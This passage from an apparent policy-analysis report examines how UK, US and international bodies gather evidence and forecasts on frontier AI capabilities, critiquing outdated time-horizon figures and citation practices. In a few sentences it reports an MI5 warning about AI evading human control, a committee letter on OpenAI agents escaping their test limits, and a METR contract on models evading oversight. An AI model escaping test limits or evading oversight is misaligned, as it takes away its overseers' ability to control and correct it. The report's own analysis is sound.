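Fifteen interviews and a partial search of the literature can show what experts disagree about but rarely settle the disagreement. POST doesn't try to settle it, because it gives no conclusions of its own. Suppose one interviewee expects AI to replace half of all junior programmers by 2028 and another expects no net loss of jobs. The briefing will set out both views and the evidence for each, and an MP will have to decide which is more likely. This keeps the briefing acceptable to every party, but nobody can score POST's record as they could a forecaster's.

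POST's literature reviews include "grey literature", meaning reports published outside academic journals, so a student could cite outside forecasting groups such as Epoch AI or METR. But POST's standard outline has no heading for trends in what models can do. The closest item is a suggestion to cover "timescales for deployment" among the technical challenges. Whether a briefing uses time horizons or forecasting surveys therefore depends mostly on its topic and on whom the student interviews.

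### Three recent reviews

POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*, published on 23 December 2025, examines how British workplaces use AI and how this affects job opportunities and working conditions. The Institute for the Future of Work lists three pieces of its own research that POST cited. One describes how automation can change a job without eliminating it, for instance by making the work more intense or letting people do it remotely. Another found that when firms automated, British regions better prepared for AI gained more jobs. The third, a survey of 5,000 workers, found that AI had made their work more intense.

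This workplace evidence is relevant to the question POST asked, but none of it measures how fast models are improving. The regions best prepared for AI may also be richer or have better-educated workers, so they might have gained more jobs anyway. MPs who read a survey learn about the AI tools people had when it was taken, which could be much weaker than those in use when a new employment law takes effect.

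IFOW contributed to the briefing and is cited in it. It also reviewed the draft, because POST's rule is to consult everyone it names. This is a good way to catch misquotations, but an organisation is unlikely to object that a briefing relies too much on its work. POST reduces this problem by also sending drafts to people with opposing views.

A Commons committee took up the same subject within six months. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* lists a hearing on 16 June 2026, and witnesses to the inquiry included the Trades Union Congress, the chairman of Skills England and the AI minister. The briefing may have helped prompt the inquiry, since committees often use POST's work to choose subjects and define terms, but MPs had plenty of other reasons to look into AI and jobs. Bennett counts citations of POST research in 54 debates, committee reports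 and library briefings between January and July 2025. The count misses private use, as he points out, and a citation doesn't show that a briefing changed anyone's mind.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Science & Tech Spotlight*, released on 10 September 2025, explains AI agents to members of Congress. Supporters expect agents to make work such as data entry more efficient, while policymakers worry about misuse, unintended consequences and lost jobs. GAO's main finding on capability was that current agents were limited to specific purposes, such as software development.

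The finding was reasonable at the time but soon became partly outdated. By Stein's count of tool downloads, programming still dominated in February 2026, but general-purpose tools had spread quickly. A member of Congress who read the Spotlight in the spring of 2026 would have understood what agents were mainly used for but underestimated how much they could reach.

The Congressional Research Service published a brief by 10 July explaining President Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models and cybersecurity, less than six weeks after he signed it. The brief covers the order task by task and includes any deadlines. For example, the federal personnel office had until 1 August to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, while the Justice Department had to prioritize AI-assisted cybercrime but had no deadline. The analysts also found some of the tasks similar to those in President Biden's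 2023 order on AI, which Trump had rescinded.

A new order could make that brief wrong, but a new model release couldn't. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) also organises much of its other work on AI by area of policy. Its publications guide, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), has headings that include health care, infrastructure and patents. This arrangement is more useful to legislators considering a bill than to those who want to know how capable the next model will be.

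### Whether a review is out of date when it appears

Critics of OTA complained about slow reports at a time when technology changed over years. Frontier models change every few months, so a review that takes half a year could describe models that nobody uses any more. POST's employment briefing gives some idea of how serious this is. If POST kept to its standard timetable, the dates were roughly these:

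| Stage | Date, counting back from publication | Frontier AI news since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Research begins | 23 September 2025 | |
| Interviews end | 28 October | AISI's study of what AI still can't do |
| First draft finished | 18 November | |
| Outside review begins | 2 December | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Outside review ends | 16 December | GPT-5.2 |
| Publication | 23 December | AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* |

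On this timetable, two leading models came out after the first draft, and AISI published its most important report on trends in the week before the briefing came out, when the outside reviewers had finished. POST could have added a sentence about the models or the report during the final edit, but it couldn't have repeated the interviews. The delay probably mattered little for a briefing on working conditions, because few British employers would have changed how they organise work because of a model that was four weeks old.

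The delay would matter more in a briefing about capability itself. AISI has made two estimates of how quickly the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles: every eight months and every 4.7 months. At those rates, the length grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in half a year, so a briefing whose evidence was six months old on publication would understate it by about that much. After two years, the briefing would understate it by a factor of at least eight.

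Most of the error therefore builds up after publication, and POST's policy of not normally updating its briefings makes this worse. Even if POST halved the time it takes to write a briefing, MPs still using it two years later would have badly outdated figures.

This had practical consequences in December 2025, when MPs debated AI safety. POST's explainer on AI was two years old, its briefing on AI policy dated from January 2024, and its short piece on AI's effects on society dated from May 2024. Of the 15 items in POST's *Digital technologies* from February 2025 to March 2026, only the employment briefing has AI in its title, and POST published that after the debate. According to Westminster Brief, the MP who opened the debate thanked two people from PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, for helping him prepare. He urged all MPs to read the group's briefing.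 POST can't publish a new document whenever a new model appears, as a campaign group can, but MPs didn't have to rely on campaigners because the Commons Library also briefs them.

### What lasts longer than a score

Defenders of these reviews can reply that legislators mostly need explanations, which go out of date slowly. An MP who understands why a test in a simulated network may not predict an attack on a real one can apply the point to each new model. A balanced account of why experts disagree also stays useful for as long as the disagreement continues.

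In October 2025, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned of future risks from autonomous AI systems that may evade human control. A peer asked the government what it was doing about these risks, and the House of Lords Library wrote a briefing for the question. For the general risks of AI, it referred peers to the Library's July 2023 briefing, which was over two years old but which staff apparently still considered adequate.

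Statements can also stay true because they contain little information. POST's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the explainer that was two years old at the time of the debate, says that experts have "varying views on if, how and when" future forms of AI are achievable. That is still true, but an MP can't learn from it which experts hold which views, or whether the disagreement has narrowed since 2023.

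The reply therefore works for explanation and for balance that comes with details, but not for claims about what the best models can do, which many readers want most. POST could date each of those claims and link it to a source that its publisher keeps current, such as Epoch AI's index. That would take very little work and would not require a policy of updating whole briefings.

### POST's planned review of frontier AI

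The next AI briefing from the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) will have to deal with models changing while it is being prepared. The project, "Future of artificial intelligence (AI)", was approved on 28 July 2026 and will cover which models developers are making, what those models will be able to do, and how safe they will be. POST still listed it under *Future research* on 26 November. If the call for evidence had opened on the day of approval and everything had gone to schedule, POST would have published the briefing between 8 and 22 December at the earliest. The best models have already changed since July, most visibly with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

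The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, without waiting for the briefing. Its letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), raises the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test limits in July. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the committee, also sits on POST's board (POST, *About our board*), so she can use either route. A letter gets the government's account of a recent event much faster than a briefing could, but the minister decides how much to say, and nobody outside government reviews the answer.

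POST is trying to work faster. It already publishes short "rapid responses", and Bennett says it is developing a quicker format with the Commons Library, in which outside experts would help write brief summaries of the evidence. It also places academics in Parliament three days a week, including one who covers AI. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads* advertises a similar role for AI, digital and technology from April 2027 to March 2029. Someone in that role could explain a new evaluation to a committee soon after it appears, but the committee would be relying on one person's judgement, without the weeks of outside review that help POST's briefings win the trust of opposing parties.

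## Forecasts and trend studies that governments commission

Governments can also pay outsiders for forecasts and trend studies. They can fund a single study, sign a longer research contract, sponsor a forecasting tournament, ask independent experts for a report, or borrow a specialist for a year or two. This gives officials skills they lack and a judgement from outside their own department. But much of this work has been about wars and elections rather than frontier AI, and sponsors often say little about what they paid or how they used the results.

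### The Epoch AI interviews

In 2024 AISI funded Epoch AI to study how soon AI might take over the work of AI researchers. AI progress could then speed up sharply, so AISI also wanted to know which tests would give early warning. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers from companies, universities and non-profits for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. He asked them open questions about their work, their predictions and possible tests, then looked for themes in the answers.

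The eight researchers' predictions for the next five years varied widely. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from a plain description, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and the other four were in between. One participant regarded a productivity gain of 20–50% as an extremely optimistic upper limit. But all eight expected programming and debugging to drive automation, because those tasks take up far more of a project than coming up with the idea.

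Owen also showed them sample tasks from tests then under development. In one, the AI has to replace a language model's attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another) with a version that needs less computation, then retrain the model and measure the result. In another, it has to fix an error that arises when operations on a graphics chip run at the same time. Six of the eight thought that an AI that could do such tasks alone would automate a substantial share of researchers' hours. One estimated that automating the first task would save 60% of their time, while another estimated that it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

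The researchers suggested harder and more open-ended tasks. Five also wanted tests to measure partial automation, since a tool can save a lot of time without finishing a job by itself. Two stressed reliability. If an agent tries a new method and reports that it failed, the researcher needs to know whether the method was bad or the agent made a mistake in the code.

Eight interviews can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Even if Owen had picked the interviewees at random, six out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The study was much more useful for deciding what to measure, because interviewees who disagreed about dates mostly agreed about which tasks mattered.

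AISI's cross-post of *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* explains why the institute paid for the study but not how it used the answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later tracked software tasks that take a person at least an hour, which are fairly similar to those in the interviews. But it isn't clear whether the interviews influenced that choice, since AI companies and other government bodies were already developing such tests.

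Later studies have taken up the same question. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* is also an interview study and cites Owen's findings, and *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers. Governments can now read this newer work for free, but paying Epoch AI in 2024 let AISI ask about test design, which it needed to know about at the time.

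### The International AI Safety Report

The largest study of this kind is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at the Bletchley summit asked for in 2023. The British government commissioned the report and AISI hosts its secretariat, according to the report's press release (2026). The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 people in the secretariat, nine from AISI and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

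More than 30 people wrote the report, led by Yoshua Bengio. They first sent draft chapters to specialists, then sent a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, campaign groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decided which comments to accept, so governments could object to a finding but not delete it. Governments have more control over the UN climate panel, the IPCC, whose summaries they approve line by line.

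Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state that 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a panel member. China is among the 29, but the United States, where most frontier developers are based, is not.

The writers have freedom over the report's content, but they may not have chosen its subject. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition included. Bengio writes in his foreword that the change followed "extensive consultation", but he doesn't say who asked for it. The narrower scope makes the report more useful to a unit like AISI and less useful to a ministry concerned with AI's electricity use or its treatment of job applicants.

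### What the report expects by 2030

Bengio and colleagues think that developers could keep increasing the computing power used in training at the current rate, about fivefold a year, until around 2030. The largest training runs would then need 4–16 gigawatts of electricity. Neither energy nor chip production seems likely to prevent this growth, but a lack of money might. A frontier training run already costs about $500 million in computing alone, and the next generation could cost $1–10 billion. Companies could cut back sharply if their revenue disappoints.

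The report gives two figures for this growth, which differ by a factor of about 25. The summary of its section on 2030 gives a 125-fold increase in training compute, while the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. At fivefold growth a year, the first would take three years (5³ = 125) and the second five (5⁵ = 3,125). Growth over the four years from early 2026 to early 2030 would be 625-fold. The two figures may start from different years, but the section doesn't explain the difference.

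For software, the report extends METR's trend. It puts the 80% time horizon at about 30 minutes, doubling every seven months, and concludes that AI could complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. Three months later, AISI published its faster estimate from METR's data, a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Starting from 30 minutes in January 2026, the horizon would reach about 58 hours by January 2030 at the slower rate and nearly 1,400 hours, or about eight months of full-time work, at the faster rate. An annual report can't easily keep up with a revision that large.

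The report warns against relying on the trend because METR's tasks leave out the incomplete information and coordination that complicate real projects, and because many employers would find an 80% success rate too low. It also notes that researchers can't reliably predict when a particular capability will appear, even when average scores rise steadily.

The OECD worked with Bengio's team to fit its four scenarios into the report, and each scenario has a historical parallel. If progress stalls, AI would resemble passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at around 500 knots after three decades of rapid gains. Slower progress would be like antibiotic discovery after the 1960s, continued progress like Moore's law for computer chips, and acceleration like DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020. The parallels make the scenarios easy to remember but don't show which is most likely, and Bengio and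 colleagues report little agreement among experts on this.

The report contains some forecasts with probabilities, but its section on 2030 takes them from outside studies and doesn't present any as made for the report. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level problems from the FrontierMath test by 2027, and 75% by 2030. In their median scenario, AI uses 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

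In METR's pilot study, forecasters estimated how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' estimate, because the experts' was already higher. These forecasts are more useful to a minister than the scenarios in one respect, since they separate how likely AI is to become a good researcher from how much that would speed up AI progress.

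A government could commission more such questions without waiting for the next report. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a panel of scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters that the institute surveys every month. One round covered AI's effects on AI research, a subject on which AISI had already funded eight interviews by Epoch AI.

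GO-Science cited Bengio's report in its 2026 scenarios, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2026) summarised the report's findings for an Australian audience.

### Cosmic Bazaar

In April 2020, Britain launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for its own officials. Like Metaculus, it combines and scores many people's probability estimates. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies giving odds on questions about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Arctic sea ice and covid rates.

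The tournament belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose team sits within the Joint Intelligence Organisation and works on standards of analysis across government. INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme, reported that Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries. That year, the two programmes agreed to put the same questions, including some on AI, to their separate crowds and compare the answers. This was a good test of whether officials with access to secret information forecast differently from the public. However, INFER didn't promise in its announcement to publish the comparison, and it gave no example of an AI question.

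### RAND's tournament and who paid for it

The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which had closed by August 2026, began as Foretell at Georgetown University. In January 2022, Foretell became part of INFER, at a US government-funded laboratory at the University of Maryland (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). RAND took over INFER in 2024. The programme had collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people and scored 298 of its 409 questions. Its archive gives no reason for the closure.

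Open Philanthropy, a private foundation, provided at least part of the money for INFER. It recommended a grant of $7,993,780 over two years for the Maryland laboratory to build two forecasting platforms for policymakers. RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) calls the foundation's contribution seed funding. The government's support for the laboratory as a whole doesn't show that any agency paid for the tournament.

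Under RAND, the programme did work for government. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024) mentions an unnamed "U.S. government stakeholder" that wanted predictions on security questions, including China's AI technology. RAND researchers also compared forecasts about Chinese chip-making tools from the crowd and from RAND's analysts, to inform proposals on American leadership in AI. Neither account identifies a government contract specifically for forecasts of frontier AI. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists the UK Cabinet Office and the British science department as clients, but not what they bought.

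Some of the AI questions were nearly useless. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that, with 20 days left, the crowd gave a 1% chance that the United States would pass a law regulating AI before 1 January 2026. Any official could have guessed the same that close to the deadline. A forecast made a year earlier would have been more useful, but officials would have had to wait a year to learn whether to trust the forecasters.

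### Why American intelligence made little use of forecasting

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran large tournaments in forecasting world events. Philip Tetlock's team won, and its best participants became known as superforecasters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* reports that basic training in avoiding biases improved forecasts, beyond the gain from combining many people's answers. But it also reports that attempts to use the training and numerical probabilities in routine intelligence analysis "have fallen flat", mainly because of internal politics.

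*The Challenge of Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022) is a case study of crowd forecasting inside the US agencies, drawing on information from officials. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022), Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen look for ways to make forecasting platforms useful to policymakers and consider Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (2026), Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro propose using forecasts to supplement established methods such as scenario planning. This is less ambitious than replacing those methods, but analysts are less likely to resist it.

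A unit that monitors AI could buy excellent forecasts that nobody uses. Vague wording protects analysts, so they have little reason to switch to numbers.

### Contracts and borrowed experts

Governments usually use research contracts to ask for analysis rather than probabilities. RAND runs four research centres under long-term contracts, three for the Pentagon and one for the Department of Homeland Security. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned a study from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* examines how analysts should present AI-assisted findings so that decision-makers know how far to trust them, and does not forecast AI capabilities.

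The European Commission's contract with METR doesn't seem to include forecasts either, since it covers signs of models evading human oversight. The Commission could still be paying another group to forecast AI progress.

Governments can also bring in an expert temporarily instead of commissioning a study. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2022 roadmap with two others, was on leave from the University of Pennsylvania when it came out. He was running the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities, where he helped rewrite the rules on autonomous weapons. Someone in such a post can answer a question the same afternoon and knows what the department can do, but outsiders usually see little of the advice.

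| Arrangement | Case | Sponsor | Question | Published price | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant for one study | Epoch AI interviews, 2024 | AISI | When and how AI might automate AI research | Not stated | AISI shared the study |
| Expert report | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | UK government | What frontier AI can do, its risks and how to manage them | Not stated | GO-Science cited it |
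| Tournament for officials | Cosmic Bazaar | UK government | World events, some science and technology | Not stated | Intended to improve intelligence analysis |
| Public tournament | INFER, later RAND | Open Philanthropy at first; later government clients unnamed | Security and technology, including AI | $7,993,780 for two platforms | RAND research for US government clients |
| Research contract | CETaS study | Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ | How to present AI-assisted intelligence | Not stated | Advice to its sponsors |
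| Borrowed expert | Michael Horowitz | US Defense Department | None fixed in advance | Not stated | Policy on autonomous weapons |

### Cheaper forecasts from AI

AI may soon make part of this market obsolete. Hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and took weeks, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), and AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) supports "equal" better than "beat". Ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI.

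A few thousand dollars is very little for an institute with AISI's budget, so the time saved is probably worth more to governments than the money. An official could get a forecast in time for a meeting instead of a month after it. But governments often need answers to conditional questions, which Alexander counts among the open problems. Ministers may care less about whether a dangerous model will appear in 2028 than about how much a new testing law would reduce the chance of one. AI forecasters' success on ordinary questions doesn't yet show that they can answer conditional ones.

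### Independence, secrecy and in-house skill

An outside group can serve its sponsor's agenda even when its work is honest and accurate, because the sponsor picks the question. RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely drive its research topics. If a security department asks when a Chinese model will match the best American one, it has already decided that the race deserves more attention than whether either country can control its models. Sponsors could easily reduce this problem by letting forecasters propose some of the questions.

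The way a report describes forecasts can also mislead readers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report in which experts had guessed how their own panel would later judge AI progress. The report had presented these guesses as ordinary probabilities. An official who saw only the original headline figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

Secrecy is sometimes necessary because a public question about a weakness in the electricity network could help an attacker. It also lets a tournament for officials use classified information. But outsiders can't tell how accurate Cosmic Bazaar's forecasters are unless the government publishes their scores, which it could do without revealing the sensitive questions. RAND's archive is an example of what can be published. It preserves the accuracy rankings and how the crowd's forecast moved on each scored question.

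Governments also risk losing skills if they buy all their forecasts from outside. When RAND's programme closed, its clients kept the old forecasts but could no longer ask its forecasters new questions. Cosmic Bazaar is less exposed to this risk because its forecasters are officials, who take what they learn back to their departments. The American finding that training improves forecasts is another reason to have staff take part.

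AISI would be a good place to compare staff forecasts with those of outsiders. It already designs tests whose outcomes are clear within months, and it has made a prediction about Zero Energy. Before the next such test, it could ask its own staff and an outside group for probabilities and publish both sets afterwards. This would cost little and show whether the outsiders know something that AISI doesn't.

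## How much official reports take from outside forecasting groups

Governments get much of their outside evidence about AI trends for free. Epoch AI and METR publish their figures online, so an official can copy a figure for how fast training costs are rising and cite the page. No contract or grant records this use, so readers have to look for it in the references. Checking is worthwhile because two official reports that rely on the same METR chart aren't independent evidence, and a figure copied into a government report stays the same when the original is revised.

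### Four kinds of reliance

Officials borrow data when they repeat an outside group's measurements. For example, GO-Science's 2026 scenarios give METR's measurement of the best models' time horizon, so any error in that measurement is also in GO-Science's figure.

Officials sometimes copy an outside group's way of measuring something but run their own tests. AISI did this for the cyber trend in its Frontier AI Trends Report, using METR's method of measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. An error in METR's software tasks wouldn't affect AISI's result, but a flaw in the shared method would affect both trends, for instance if human working time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for a model.

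The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) cited outside forecasts from expert surveys and prediction platforms. In the surveys, the date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2040 to 2068. Forecasts on prediction platforms had artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving much sooner. The report's example was a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, which is a lower standard than human-level AI, so the different definitions may explain part of the gap.

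In a background citation, officials mention a work without using its results. The Government Office for Science's 2023 paper cites three works to show that people have made quantitative predictions about AI. One of them, by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, puts the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, but the office doesn't repeat that figure in its text.

### Counting the citations

The counts below cover Epoch AI, METR, Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI Futures Project and AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers. For the two GO-Science documents, a reference-list entry counts if one of these groups published it or the list names one of their staff as an author. Each entry counts once. If GO-Science uses a source in several ways, forecast takes priority as its category, then method, data or background. The totals include duplicate entries.

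The other documents aren't suited to the same method, so for them the table counts separate uses in the text, and those counts are minimums.

| Document | Count | Data | Method | Forecasts | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | 5 of 189 references | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| GO-Science, 2026 | 18 of 160 references | 9 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| AISI, Frontier AI Trends Report, 2025 | At least 2 uses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
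| CAISI, lag estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | None in the calculation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, section on 2030 | At least 4 uses | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| European Commission, summary of the AI Board's November meeting, 2026 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eighteen entries in GO-Science's 2026 list, about 11%, come from Epoch AI, its researchers or METR. Thirteen are labelled Epoch AI, more than any other organisation has, with Anthropic next at 11. Epoch AI is the author of 11 of its 13 entries and the publisher of the other two, which are by named staff. Two more entries have no label, but Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, co-wrote both. The other three are METR's work, including the 2025 paper by Kwa and colleagues that introduced the time horizon.

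Other counting rules would give somewhat different totals. The list also includes a paper by Whitfill and colleagues that forecasts METR's time horizon if growth in computing power slows. It arguably belongs in the count, but the list gives only its first author. Two entries from the company Artificial Analysis and one for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard also measure AI models. Counting all four would bring the total to 22.

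In 2023 the share from outside forecasting groups was under 3%. Of the five entries, two were AI Impacts surveys, one was the Metaculus question, and two were by Epoch AI. One of the Epoch AI entries is not labelled as such, but its lead author, Pablo Villalobos, is an Epoch AI researcher.

GO-Science changed what it borrowed from outside forecasting groups as well as how much. In 2023 it took no measurements from them, and three of the four forecasts it borrowed were people's judgements about when human-level or general AI would arrive. By 2026, nine entries on its list supplied measurements. GO-Science still borrowed four forecasts, but all came from Epoch AI and concerned money, chips, computing power or data, and none included a probability. The 2026 list contains nothing from Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute or the AI Futures Project.

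Timing explains part of this change, because METR didn't publish its time horizons until 2025 and GO-Science couldn't have used them in the first edition. But Metaculus was still running in 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute was surveying experts, so a lack of forecasts can't explain why GO-Science cited neither.

A citation count is also a poor measure of influence. METR has only three entries in the 2026 list, yet its time horizon appears in the introduction, and GO-Science discusses that measure's limits in a separate paragraph. By contrast, one of Epoch AI's entries only supports the statement that models can process more information than before. GO-Science based its higher-capability scenarios on workshops and expert judgement, and warns that they are not an extrapolation from any single benchmark. The reference list can't show how much METR's chart influenced those experts.

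Some of the citations are careless. GO-Science cites METR's paper on software tasks as a sign that models are getting better at original insights, which the paper doesn't measure. It also cites "Epoch AI, 2026f" for the trend of developers needing less computing power to train an equally good model, but the reference list stops at 2026e. The missing reference matters because the higher-adoption scenarios assume that this trend will continue.

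### The other official reports

AISI says it draws on outside research only "occasionally", and the published results support this. Besides METR's method, it cites METR's finding that time horizons have also grown in areas such as mathematics and competitive programming. It takes the gap between open and closed models from outside data, but its summary doesn't name the source, so the table leaves it out.

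CAISI borrowed even less for its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outsiders had written several of the benchmarks, but CAISI calculated the lag itself, without using Epoch AI's estimate. Because the two estimates were independent, their disagreement showed that the choice of tests could double the figure.

Only the International AI Safety Report borrows probabilities from recent forecasting studies, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute and METR.

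There is little to count for the European Union, because the Commission's summary of the AI Board's November meeting contains no figures. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cites Epoch AI in its AI scenarios, but it isn't an EU body. None of this shows what the AI Office's staff read or what METR tells them under its contract.

Three of these documents therefore rely on METR's time horizon. GO-Science repeats METR's values, AISI uses the method, and Bengio's team extends the trend. GO-Science also cites both AISI's report and Bengio's. An official who reads all three might think that three teams had independently found rapid growth. AISI ran its own tests, so its result is partly separate evidence, but the other two results would change if METR revised its figures.

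### A time horizon with two growth rates

GO-Science's use of the time horizon shows how borrowed figures go out of date. Its introduction reports a rise from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, which works out to about one every three months.

At the seven-month doubling time in GO-Science's evidence annex, the horizon would have doubled only 3.3 times in those 23 months, growing less than tenfold, to about 39 minutes.

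Both rates come from METR. The seven-month figure is from 2025, when METR fitted a line through models released since 2019. By January 2026 METR had newer models and a revised set of tasks, and it published three doubling times for different starting dates. Applying each to GO-Science's starting point of 4 minutes gives very different results:

| Models released since | METR's doubling time, January 2026 | 4 minutes becomes, after 23 months |
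|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 48 minutes |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 2.7 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 15.5 hours |

Only the last row comes close to 12 hours. The annex was therefore consistent with the long-run trend, which METR still put at a doubling every six to seven months. But GO-Science wrote that the length "is doubling" at this rate, without saying which years the rate covered. By June 2026 that rate no longer described recent progress, and METR's faster estimate had been public for about five months.

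The three-month doubling time also needs some caution because it depends on where the series starts. METR's January table gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had hardly moved a year later, when GO-Science's comparison begins. Measured from GPT-4, the horizon took 35 months to reach 12 hours, doubling about every 4.6 months. Measurement errors matter less. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, but an error of that size in the 12-hour figure would change the three-month doubling time by only a few days.

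A department looking up when AI could take over month-long software projects might find either early 2027 or spring 2028, depending on which page it read.

### Computing power, chips and open models

GO-Science also writes that the computing power used to train AI models has grown by "more than 400%" each year since 2010. It cites a 2024 Epoch AI page by Rahman and Owen, whose title gives a doubling time of roughly six months. Doubling every six months is a fourfold increase each year, or growth of 300%, whereas growth of 400% would be a fivefold increase.

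Someone most likely read "four times" as "400% growth". GO-Science prints the sentence in quotation marks, so the mistake may have been in its source. Epoch AI's estimates also vary. The Centre for Future Generations cites it for fourfold to fivefold growth a year, so the right figure is probably between 300% and 400%. "More than 400%" is still too high, and the difference compounds. From 2010 to 2024, fourfold growth each year would multiply training compute by about 270 million, and fivefold growth by about 6 billion.

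A claim about chips has a similar problem. GO-Science says that the performance of the leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every 10 months since 2020. "In line with this trend", it expects clusters in 2028 to be up to about 20 times as powerful as today's. But the report was published in June 2026, and the 30 months from then to the end of 2028 allow only three doublings, or an eightfold increase. A 20-fold increase would take about 43 months, which would have to start in spring 2025, so Epoch AI may have made the estimate then. If so, GO-Science copied a number that compared 2028 clusters with those of spring 2025, not those of June 2026.

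GO-Science's figure for the lag between closed and open-weight models was also out of date, though less seriously. It comes from a 2025 Epoch AI page, but Epoch AI published a slightly longer estimate a few weeks before GO-Science's report came out. A report that takes months to write can't include every late revision, but it could give the measurement date beside the figure.

Forecasts also go out of date. In 2023 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) cited an estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that demand for high-quality language data would exceed supply by 2026. In the 2026 edition, GO-Science cites Epoch AI's view that public human-written text may run out before 2030. The two forecasts don't cover exactly the same data, so the second doesn't prove the first wrong. But a reader still relying on the 2023 paper would think the shortage had already begun.

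Epoch AI and METR, which produced these numbers, could have caught most of the errors in an afternoon. GO-Science thanks 16 outside experts from universities, think tanks and companies such as Google DeepMind and IBM for advice or review, but it lists none as working for either group. Asking both groups to check the passages that cite them would take little effort and wouldn't threaten the report's independence, as long as GO-Science kept the final say over the text.

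### Why data travel further than probabilities

In 2023 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) explained some of its reluctance to use forecasts, calling quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". It argued that forecasts rest on assumptions, can draw on too narrow a pool of experts, and often over- or underestimate technological progress. They may also leave out the effects of laws, workplace culture and public attitudes, or of combining several AI systems. It also doubted surveys about when AI will reach a given capability, because they use different definitions and can have small samples, poor design and selection bias.

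These criticisms are fair, but most also apply to trend data. A doubling time doesn't account for new laws or public attitudes, and anyone who extends it to 2030 is making a forecast without stating how likely it is. The office also quoted survey dates for human-level AI shortly after criticising such surveys, so it evidently thought weak forecasts were better than none.

The office was also willing to use probabilities. The 2023 paper includes the intelligence profession's probability yardstick, which ties phrases to numerical ranges, such as 25–35% for "unlikely" and 80–90% for "highly likely". The paper describes it as "almost certain" (95–100%) that frontier models will become more capable over the next few years, provided developers still have the data, computing power, money and skills. Few people would have disagreed with that forecast, and the office could have used the same scale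 for more difficult questions, such as whether open models would catch up by a given date.

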